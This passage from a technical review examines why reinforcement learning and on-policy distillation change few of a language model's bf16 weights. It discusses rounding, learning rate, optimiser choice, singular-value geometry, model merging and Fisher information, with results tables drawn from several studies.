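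How recently the model had generated the answers mattered much less. In one test, the model trained on the same batch of its own answers for up to 32 steps before it sampled new ones. Per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5 per cent, so sparse updates do not require strict on-policy sampling. However, these answers still came from a recent version of the model, so the test cannot rule out an effect of familiarity.

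GRPO training became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to large steps because the model produces its own training data, so a step that damages the model also damages the next batch of answers. In SFT on outside examples, a bad step doesn't change the answers the model trains on. Developers therefore usually choose higher learning rates for SFT. At a rate of 0.00001, the weight of 0.02 would need about 8 steps to change instead of 26.

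This makes it hard to interpret the contrast between SFT and later training in the released models. If the SFT stages used larger steps, rounding would have hidden less of their effect, even if both methods pushed the weights in equally consistent directions.

In the PPO experiment, most of the critic's weights changed, while most of the policy's did not. The learning rate could easily account for much of this difference. The settings published by Mukherjee and colleagues give the critic a rate of 0.00001, ten times the 0.000001 they used for their other AdamW training.

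### The same training in fp32

In *RL's Razor*, a study of why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how the number format affects the sparsity of updates. They first saw sparse updates when training in bf16. When they repeated the training in fp32, the models performed identically but their weight changes were not sparse. The changes had full rank with every training method they tried.

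For a weight near 0.02, the midpoint between neighbouring fp32 values is only about 0.000000001 away. A step of 0.000003 is over 3,000 times larger, so it changes the stored weight immediately. This is why training in fp32 removes sparsity even when the reward and the source of the answers stay the same.

The test is described in only a short paragraph, without percentages, so it is unclear how large the newly visible changes were. The earlier counts of released models ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so an fp32 run could change every weight and still look sparse if most of the changes were that small. Even so, the identical performance suggests that the many small changes bf16 had removed were unnecessary.

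### Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a much simpler optimiser than AdamW. It multiplies the current gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight, so small gradients give small steps. Researchers have long considered it a poor choice for training large language models. Mukherjee and colleagues tried SGD in reinforcement learning and found that it worked about as well as AdamW while changing far fewer weights.

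| Model and training task | Weights changed by AdamW (%) | Weights changed by SGD (%) | Score with AdamW | Score with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 8.70 | 0.01 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 8.91 | 0.06 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 7.99 | 0.06 | 41.8 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic tasks | 13.31 | 0.16 | 64.5 | 63.0 |

SGD changed about 80 times fewer weights than AdamW in the longest run, which used synthetic tasks, and several hundred times fewer in the largest model. The code scores are averages over four programming tests, and the other scores are averages over six tests, mostly of maths. The limit per answer was about 3,000 tokens for the maths runs and 16,000 for the synthetic tasks.

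The scores are too noisy to show that SGD is better for maths. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises that test's score by 3.3 points. When the smaller maths model could write longer answers, AdamW scored 58.2 and SGD 56.8. SGD has a larger advantage on code, but that result comes from a single model. The table of maths scores leaves out the models before training, so it does not show how much either optimiser improved them. The training curves show rewards rising with both.

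Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW changes more weights because it enlarges small updates. Suppose one weight's gradient is always 0.0001 and another's is always 0.0000001. SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW divides each gradient by its own usual size and moves both weights equally far, so the second may cross a rounding midpoint it would not have reached with SGD.

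Results from two other optimisers support this explanation. RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight but applies it to the current gradient rather than an average of past gradients, left about 86 per cent of the weights unchanged, somewhat fewer than AdamW. SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients but does not adapt the step sizes, left at least 99.9 per cent unchanged, as plain SGD did.

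The SGD runs also took smaller steps than the AdamW runs, so adaptation is not the only difference between them. SGD's learning rate was 0.1 and AdamW's was 0.000001, but AdamW also divides by the typical size of the gradient, and these gradients were tiny. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that AdamW in effect multiplied the gradients during a code run by a number mostly between 1 and 10. SGD multiplied them by 0.1, so it moved most weights perhaps 10 to 100 times less for the same gradient. In a separate test, SGD reached a similar reward with a learning rate of 1. Counting the changed weights at that setting would help to separate the effect of adaptation from that of step size.

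SGD's changes also spread over fewer directions than AdamW's. About a quarter of the possible directions accounted for 99 per cent of the squared size of SGD's changes, while for AdamW it took 85 to 90 per cent of the directions. This is partly due to sparsity. If only 0.01 per cent of the entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix change, the update has about 1,680 nonzero entries, so its rank cannot exceed 41 per cent of the maximum.

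### SFT and reinforcement learning at the same learning rate

None of the studies discussed so far counts the weights changed by SFT and by reinforcement learning at the same learning rate, number of steps and precision. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on code with SFT and with GRPO, using the same learning rate (0.000001) and batch size. They recorded the state of AdamW at step 50 and compared the gradients and running averages, but did not compare the number of changed weights.

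The cosine similarity between the current gradient and the average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in GRPO (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation). If this is typical, SFT keeps pushing the weights the same way, which is necessary for the weight of 0.02 to cross its midpoint, while the pushes in GRPO largely cancel out. SFT would then change more bf16 values than GRPO even with the same learning rate. The cancelling would also explain why so many Qwen3 weights ended where they had started.

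This is still weak evidence for a difference in sparsity. It comes from one model at one step, and the largest gradients dominate the cosine similarity, so most weights could behave differently. The SFT run also used answers the model hadn't generated, so the consistent direction could come from the data rather than the SFT loss. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the same settings would help distinguish these explanations.

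Reinforcement learning therefore changes few of a model's weights in bf16, but practically all of them in fp32. The bf16 values matter in practice because the model computes with them. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bf16 values to the machines that generated answers, an average of 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes, and those machines reconstructed the new bf16 model exactly. It is unknown how much of the contrast with SFT would remain at equal learning rates.

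## Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Rounding explains why a small update may leave a bf16 weight unchanged, but not why some weights receive larger updates than others. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the starting model determines where the changes occur, and that reinforcement learning avoids the weights that matter most to what the model already computes.

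### A recount without the fixed tolerance

The earlier count for released models treated a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by up to 0.00001, which hides changes in small weights. Zhu and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged only if the values differ by at most a thousandth of the larger one. Neighbouring bf16 values differ by at least 1/256 of the larger one, so only weights with identical stored values count as unchanged.

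| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, five models | 36.3 to 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLVR | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | RLVR | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, two models | 79.7 and 79.9 |
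| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7 |

RLVR still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but more than the earlier count suggested. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models and found 77.4 and 70.3 per cent of weights unchanged. The stricter rule gives 53.8 and 45.5 per cent.

The two Qwen3-14B models make a better comparison than most because they started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores. SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and RLVR left 68.3 per cent unchanged, though the two runs may have used different learning rates.

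Several things probably contribute to the wide range for RLVR. The starting model seems to matter, since the five lowest figures all come from the same one. Training length matters too. The two lowest figures belong to versions of NV-ProRL, which trained for over 3,000 steps. Wu and colleagues also found that sparsity fell gradually during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion weights, while accuracy went up and down. The 30-billion-weight model uses only about a tenth of its weights for any one token, so each weight may get fewer updates. The learning rate also matters, since most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised it. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributes.

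### Principal directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece takes one input direction $v_i$, turns it into one output direction $u_i$ and stretches it by a factor $\sigma_i$, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The principal directions are the ones with the largest singular values. A small example is

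$$\begin{pmatrix}9&2\\2&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left stretches the direction $(2,1)$ by 10 and the direction $(1,-2)$ by 5. The two matrices on the right are the pieces for those two directions, and the first is the principal one.

Zhu and colleagues call a weight principal if its entry is among the largest in an approximation of the matrix that keeps only the leading pieces. Principal weights need not be the largest weights in the matrix itself. In the example, the 6 is the second-largest weight, but its entry in the principal piece is only 2, the smallest. Earlier work on SFT found that disturbing principal weights sharply damages a model's reasoning.

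### The three-part theory

The theory begins with a limit on how far one update can shift the model's outputs. A policy gradient makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less so, which means that the distribution it aims for in one step is close to the current one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the KL divergence between the new and old model is at most about the divergence between that target and the old model. They then convert this into a limit on the weights. If the divergence is at most $K$, then

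$$\|\Delta\theta\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the outputs react to a change in the least sensitive direction that the update uses.

The proof assumes that $\mu$ is greater than zero, because limiting how much the outputs change doesn't always limit how much the weights change. The earlier matrix $E$, for example, changed all sixteen weights of a toy model without affecting its outputs. When the outputs barely react to a change in the weights, $\mu$ is close to zero and the bound allows large changes. This is a difficulty for the theory, because its next step is the claim that updates favour these insensitive directions.

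For training without a KL penalty, the proof assumes that clipping keeps every token's probability ratio within the allowed band. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to push the ratio further. The limit also covers each step rather than the whole run, and in a run without the penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

The second part of the theory concerns where a limited update goes. Two standard theorems limit how much a small change to a matrix can affect its leading structure: no singular value can shift by more than the size of the change, and the leading directions can turn only by an angle whose sine is at most that size divided by the gap to the next singular value. The gap in the example is 5, so a change of size 0.1 can turn the leading direction by at most about one degree.

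These theorems hold for any small change, including one made by SFT, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning avoids principal directions. Zhu and colleagues infer that it does from measurements. They reason that moving along a principal direction would change the outputs a lot, so an update with a limited effect on the outputs has to follow other directions.

Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, and the weights that received them look untouched.

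### Changes in singular values

Zhu and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. RLVR left the singular values almost the same and turned the leading singular directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. They found the same stability in models trained to use tools over many steps and in two models trained with DPO and SimPO, so it requires neither a right-or-wrong reward nor fresh sampling.

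But a smaller update would disturb the singular values less even without any steering. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, corrected for this. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can change in a million independent ways, and to a first approximation only 1,000 of them alter its singular values. About a thousandth of a random change's squared size therefore goes into changing the singular values.

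In the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model, RLVR changed the singular values by 1.02 to 1.35 times as much as expected from a random change of the same size, averaged within each type of matrix. The SFT stage before it changed them by 89 to 1,364 times as much as expected. SFT is therefore the method with the unusual pattern, and the follow-up accepts that RLVR shows no strong preference for preserving the singular values. This weakens the claim that geometry steers RLVR, although the comparison covers all singular values together and doesn't test the principal directions separately.

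The small changes in singular values are also mostly unnecessary for the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original singular values of a model trained with RLVR but kept its new directions, most of the improvement remained. Putting the new singular values into the original model did not produce a comparable gain. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with its singular values fixed from the start, and it needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary AdamW reached in 400.

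*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the largest singular value of the weight change $\Delta W$ stands out above a long tail of smaller ones. Most of the gain in reasoning comes from the direction with the largest singular value, though it accounts for less than half of the squared size of the change. The change can still have the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small.

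### Positions of the changed weights

To test whether RLVR keeps changing the same weights, Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model. Of the weights in one layer that had changed in at least one of a pair of models, between 55 and 60 per cent had changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. In the attention matrices, which bring in information from earlier tokens, the changed weights formed stripes along rows or columns. In a separate run, the stripes appeared early and persisted as more weights changed. The paper describes the five data sets as disjoint, but its table lists the same mixture for both versions of NV-ProRL.

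The changed weights included fewer principal weights and more small weights than expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues take the shortage of principal weights as evidence of steering. Rounding could also cause it, because principal weights are often large and so harder to change in bf16. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, which is consistent with both explanations. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of equal size would help distinguish the two explanations.

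They also changed the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computes. Swapping two columns of one matrix, for example, leaves the outputs the same if the next matrix is adjusted to match. In a similar way, they rotated the values inside the attention part of both layers, and in one layer they also reordered the attention heads, which work in parallel. After training, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run dropped to chance in these two layers and stayed high in the others.

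Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the pattern. The test shows that the pattern depends on the particular starting weights and not just on the position in the network. But the rotations leave every singular value unchanged and move both the small weights and the principal weights to new places. A pattern caused by rounding would move with the small weights, so the test cannot establish that RLVR avoids principal directions.

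### Training only some of the weights

In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues chose a set of weights before training and froze the rest. The scores are averages over four sets of competition maths problems.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights (%) | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
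| Small | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores and moved the model's outputs away from the starting model's most slowly. The scores were about 1.5 points lower than those from training the non-principal half, a modest difference for single training runs.

The experiment includes the random control that the masking test by Mukherjee and colleagues lacked. After 500 steps, training only the chosen 74 per cent of weights gave a score 1.5 points higher than training a random 74 per cent, but nearly all of that gap came from one test with 30 problems. The experiment did not include a random 50 per cent, so it is unclear whether training the principal weights is worse than training an arbitrary half of the model. Training only the small weights, 59 per cent of the model, worked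 well, which again fits both explanations. Adapters built on principal directions brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA.

### Merging separately trained models

Model merging combines two models that were trained from the same starting model for different purposes. It adds some combination of their weight changes to the starting model, with no further training. Wu and colleagues found that this worked badly for RLVR models, although it should be easy if reinforcement learning makes few changes. The table gives their results from applying established merging methods to models with 7 billion weights. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems.

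| Pair | Test | Starting model | Average of the two models | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | GSM8K | 86.0 | 89.1 | 73.0 to 83.2 |
| RLVR | MATH | 71.5 | 76.3 | 53.5 to 63.4 |
| SFT | GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.5 | 90.9 to 95.5 |
| SFT | MATH | 71.5 | 58.5 | 71.1 to 72.3 |

The merged RLVR models did worse than the model they started from. Wu and colleagues call this the sparsity curse and suggest that separate runs find incompatible shortcuts. When two models conflict over a weight, their merging method favours the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. This raised the scores to 86.6 and 70.8, still below the average of the two models.

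The contrast with SFT is less clear than it looks. One of the SFT models had fallen to 45.5 on MATH, so merging mostly repaired that damage. In the SFT pair with 1.5 billion weights, every merging method gave a lower MATH score than the average of the two models. The scores may also include a copying error, since they are identical for simple averaging on both tests for two different RLVR pairs. The models came from different developers, who used different data and training settings.

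Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, got the opposite result. They trained models themselves with SFT and GRPO on five tasks, including maths, code and logic puzzles, and merged them in pairs. When the merging method dropped small changes and resolved conflicting signs, the GRPO models lost 7.1 per cent of their performance and the SFT models 19 per cent. With simple averaging, the losses were 17 and 22 per cent. This experiment is better evidence about the training method than a comparison of unrelated releases, and it makes a general sparsity curse unlikely.

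Ren and colleagues also measured the overall size of the weight changes after maths training, which was 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as SFT, so its smaller change suggests that training on the model's own answers accounts for much of the difference. They argue that reinforcement learning updates also shrink as the model improves, because questions it always answers correctly stop contributing. Different learning rates or numbers of steps could also produce such gaps.

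### Same positions, different directions

In two pairs of RLVR models, Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, with cosine similarities close to zero. This is compatible with the finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights, because overlap depends only on whether a weight changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the sign and size of the change. For example, the changes $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1,0,0)$ affect the same four positions but have a cosine similarity of zero.

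One of the 7-billion-weight pairs fits this description well. Training changed 14.3 per cent of the weights in one model and 23.3 per cent in the other, so chance alone would give an overlap of 3.3 per cent of the model. The actual overlap was 11.5 per cent. Of the weights that changed in both models, 49 per cent moved in opposite directions, about what chance would produce. Rounding offers a simple explanation, because a small weight changes easily in either direction. On this account, the starting model influences which weights change, while the data and the sampled answers determine the direction.

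Not every pair behaves this way. In one pair, 18.5 per cent of the weights changed in both the maths model and the code model, and only a tenth of these moved in opposite directions. Models merged with the established methods still scored at most 16.5 per cent on a programming test, compared with 36.6 per cent for the code model alone, so opposing changes are unlikely to be the main reason merging failed.

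Nearly orthogonal changes can also be merged without a clear loss in performance. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B to operate apps, one on easier tasks and one on harder ones. The adapters' changes overlapped in 65 per cent of positions but had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10. The overlap in positions comes from LoRA itself, which changes almost every entry. The slight similarity in direction seems to come from training, since random adapters of the same shape had a similarity below 0.0001. The merged models completed 14.3 and 15.5 per cent of 168 test tasks, compared with 16.1 per cent for a model trained on both sets and 6.6 per cent for the starting model. The differences between the merged and jointly trained models are well within the noise, although joint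 training did better on a score that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

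## Distillation with detailed feedback that still changes few weights

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. If reinforcement learning changes few weights because a right-or-wrong reward contains little information, on-policy distillation should change many.

In a common version of the method, the coefficient on each token is $\log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose the student writes "14 × 3 = 32". If the student gives "32" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the coefficient on "32" is about −6. Tokens on which the two models agree get a coefficient near zero, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same coefficient.

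### Most weights stay the same

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, compared 13 pairs of models before and after training. They converted all weights to bf16 before counting how many had changed. Seven of the trained models came from on-policy distillation, which left between 62.2 and 82.4 per cent of the weights unchanged. The table lists the pairs that allow the closest comparisons. DeepScaleR and JustRL, which served as teachers, are models that other developers had trained with RLVR from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. Qwen2.5-VL also accepts images.

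| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR (DeepScaleR itself) | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on JustRL's answers | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On-policy distillation from JustRL | 69.3 |
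| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR (JustRL itself) | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | On-policy distillation | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RLVR | 84.7 |

These counts show that updates can be sparse without a sparse reward. A sparse reward also doesn't guarantee sparse updates, since RLVR changed about two thirds of JustRL's weights. Relative to the starting weights, JustRL's overall update was about seven times as large as DeepScaleR's.

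The comparison with SFT is less controlled. SFT and distillation shared a starting model, a teacher and a set of maths questions, but SFT used a learning rate of 0.00001 rather than 0.000001 and made three passes through the questions instead of one. The teachers are also unusually closely related to the student. DeepScaleR shares 77 per cent of its weights with the model it was teaching, so the two probably make similar predictions for most tokens, and the feedback, although dense in principle, may be close to zero most of the time.

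Distillation from a larger teacher changed a larger share of the weights. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, which left 8.1 per cent of the weights unchanged. Starting from that model, they ran distillation with a 32-billion-weight teacher and, separately, RLVR. Both runs used the same maths questions and a learning rate of 0.000001. Distillation left 51.6 per cent of the weights unchanged and RLVR left 77.2 per cent, so distillation changed about twice as many weights, even though it took about 300 steps and RLVR about 1,000. With other teachers, other student sizes or programming data, distillation left between 48.6 and 57.1 per cent unchanged.

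Detailed feedback therefore seems to change more weights, though not as many as SFT does. One plausible reason is that a teacher repeatedly pushes the same tokens in the same direction, while the pushes in GRPO largely cancel out. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that distillation moved the weights further overall than RLVR did.

### The same distillation with the teacher's answers

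The distillation runs above don't establish that training on the model's own answers keeps the updates sparse, because they don't vary the source of the answers while holding everything else fixed. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) made that comparison in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, and their results are the strongest objection to the claim.

The experiments distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into a 1-billion-weight Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The student wrote the training answers in some runs, and the teacher wrote them in others. In both cases, the loss compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Each run lasted 150 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

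At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85.3 and 89.6 per cent of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their starting values, compared with 51.9 to 60.0 per cent at 0.00005. Teacher-written answers gave updates at least as sparse as student-written ones in every matched comparison. On the arithmetic task, Piskorz and colleagues also tried learning rates in between, and sparsity fell roughly linearly as the rate rose. Neither mixing the two models' predictions while generating the answers nor removing gradient clipping made much difference.

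Accuracy was 71 to 73 per cent at both learning rates when the loss was one direction of the KL divergence. The higher rate changed more than three times as many weights without improving accuracy, so the number of changed weights is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model has learned.

The experiment differs from ordinary SFT, however. In SFT, each example has one correct next token, and the loss favors that token even if several others would be acceptable. The teacher's full probabilities give weight to all the acceptable tokens, which should make the training signal gentler and less noisy. The teachers also came from the same model family as the students, and training lasted only 150 steps, compared with at least 2,800 for the SFT run on JustRL's answers. Training on human-written solutions could still produce dense updates because the answers are unfamiliar to the model. Even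 so, the experiment shows that a model can train on answers it didn't write while leaving most of its weights unchanged, and that a fivefold change in learning rate affects how many weights change far more than who wrote the answers does.

The best evidence that on-policy data keeps most weights unchanged is still the earlier rejection-sampling controls, in which SFT on a model's own answers changed few weights. But nobody matched the learning rates and step counts of those controls to those of the dense SFT runs. There is good evidence that the sparse reward isn't the cause, but the evidence for on-policy data is much weaker, and learning rate and training length could account for much of the contrast.

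### Full rank, but a few strong directions

The changes from distillation have full rank, as those from reinforcement learning do. Yu and colleagues also computed the stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate the change:

$$\text{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the weight change, largest first. A change with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.3, because most of its squared size lies in one direction.

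With DeepScaleR as the teacher, the median stable rank of the weight change was 9.2 for distillation and 46.5 for SFT. The 16 strongest directions, out of about 1,500 in most matrices, accounted for 29 per cent of the squared size of the change for distillation and 15 per cent for SFT. DeepScaleR's own RLVR update fell between the two on both measures.

To find out whether the strongest directions account for the improvement, Yu and colleagues kept only the top 1 per cent of directions in the change to each matrix, scaled the result up to the change's original size and added it to the starting model. They tested the models on two years of AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems a year, and averaged the scores over 16 answers per problem.

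| Training | Contest | Starting model | Full change | Top 1% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| Distillation | AIME 2025 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| SFT | AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 1.7 |
| SFT | AIME 2025 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 1.5 |

For distillation, the few strong directions were enough. The SFT model collapsed, possibly because of the rescaling. The SFT change was about 17 times larger before rescaling. Restoring its size after discarding 85 per cent of the squared total means multiplying what is left by about 2.6, compared with 1.9 for distillation. Moving a model that far along a few directions could break it even if those directions contained everything useful. Running the test without rescaling, or on an SFT model trained with smaller steps, would show whether the rescaling caused the collapse.

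About a fifth of the way through training, Shen and colleagues took the 16 strongest directions in each matrix of weight changes and allowed further changes only along those directions. Distillation did about as well as it had without the restriction, while SFT did worse. They also varied parts of the distillation setup one at a time. The stable rank hardly changed when only a random quarter of the tokens received feedback, or when the teacher wrote the answers, although the teacher's answers made the update slightly larger. Mixing in enough of the GRPO signal did change the stable rank. The few strong directions therefore seem to come from the teacher's feedback itself, not from the amount of feedback or who wrote the answers.

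### Fisher information and the size of the gradient

Another line of work starts from the model before training and asks how sensitive its outputs are to each weight. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let

$$h_i(y) = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

be the rate at which the log probability of the answer changes with weight $i$. The diagonal Fisher information of that weight is the average square of this rate over the model's own answers:

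$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[h_i(y)^2\right].$$

(These values are the diagonal entries of the full Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights.) Changing the weight by a small amount $\delta$ shifts the model's outputs by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 F_i\delta^2$, so a weight with low Fisher information can change somewhat before the outputs change notably. The definition doesn't involve a reward, a teacher or a set of examples.

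The Fisher information also limits the expected gradient in all three kinds of training. In SFT, let $\nu(y)$ be the probability that the example answer is $y$. The gradient for weight $i$, in the direction that raises the probability of the examples, is

$$g_i = \sum_y \nu(y)\,h_i(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nu(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,h_i(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\nu(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1\right)h_i(y)\right].$$

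The last step subtracts 1, which changes nothing because $h_i$ averages to zero over the model's own answers. The gradients of reinforcement learning and distillation have the same form, $g_i = \mathbb{E}[a\,h_i]$, with a different factor $a$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}.$$

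| Method | Factor $a$ | Average of $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward minus the average reward for the question | Variance of the reward |
| SFT | $\nu(y)/\pi_\theta(y) - 1$ | $\sum_y \nu(y)^2/\pi_\theta(y) - 1$ |
| On-policy distillation | Sum of the token coefficients minus its average | Variance of that sum |

With a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is at most 0.25, so the expected gradient in reinforcement learning is at most half of $\sqrt{F_i}$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises the limit to about $\sqrt{F_i}$. Distillation has no such fixed limit. If the student's and teacher's probabilities differ at 100 tokens, 50–50 against 60–40 each time, and the differences are independent, the variance is about 4.1 and the limit is about $2\sqrt{F_i}$. The limit is higher if the probabilities differ more or the answer is longer.

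For SFT, the factor grows when the examples are unlikely under the model. If the data always give the same answer and the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, the average of $a^2$ is 1. If the probability is 0.01, the average is 99 and the limit on the gradient is ten times higher. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning on freshly sampled answers, the average is $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. With a quarter correct, the limit is only $1.7\sqrt{F_i}$, even though this method uses the SFT loss.

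The bound is too loose to be useful for long fixed answers, though. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the limit rises to about 38,000 times $\sqrt{F_i}$. The bound therefore allows enormous gradients even though every token is likely. It can explain why gradients are small in reinforcement learning, but it can't show that they are large in SFT.

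A model's confidence helps explain why so many weights have low Fisher information. At a single position, a weight's Fisher information is the variance of its effect on the scores of the possible next tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If two tokens split the probability evenly and the weight's effects on their scores differ by $d$, the variance is $0.25d^2$. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, the variance is $0.0099d^2$, about 25 times smaller. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average Fisher information was 0.16 times what it would have been if all tokens in the vocabulary had been equally likely. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the ratio was 0.04.

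Researchers tested the link between Fisher information and gradients on the same model, estimating the Fisher information from 800 answers and the gradient from 2,400 answers to other questions. Of the 1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, 47.4 per cent were also in the top 1 per cent by Fisher information, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. Part of this overlap would appear even if the true gradients were all zero, because a gradient estimated from a limited number of answers contains noise, and the noise is larger for weights with larger $h_i$, which are the ones with high Fisher information.

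Small gradients also don't guarantee small changes. The bound covers the expected gradient at one step, not the sum of thousands of noisy steps, and AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its usual size. The bound fits plain SGD better because SGD doesn't rescale the gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD changed far fewer weights than AdamW. The condition is sufficient for a small gradient but not necessary, because a weight with high Fisher information can have a tiny gradient if its effects on rewarded and unrewarded answers cancel.

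### Choosing the weights before training

If Fisher information identifies the weights that matter, training only those should work nearly as well as training all of them. The same researchers selected weights once, before training, and froze the rest. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, using AdamW and a variant of GRPO. For comparison, they also trained random subsets of the same size. The starting model scored 22.7 per cent on MATH500, and training all the weights raised this to 56.4 per cent, averaged over four runs.

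| Share of weights trained (%) | Score, highest Fisher information | Share of the full gain (%) | Score, random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.7 | 80.0 | 23.2 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 85.2 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 92.9 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 55.0 | 95.9 | 31.1 |
| 5 | 56.0 | 98.8 | 47.6 |

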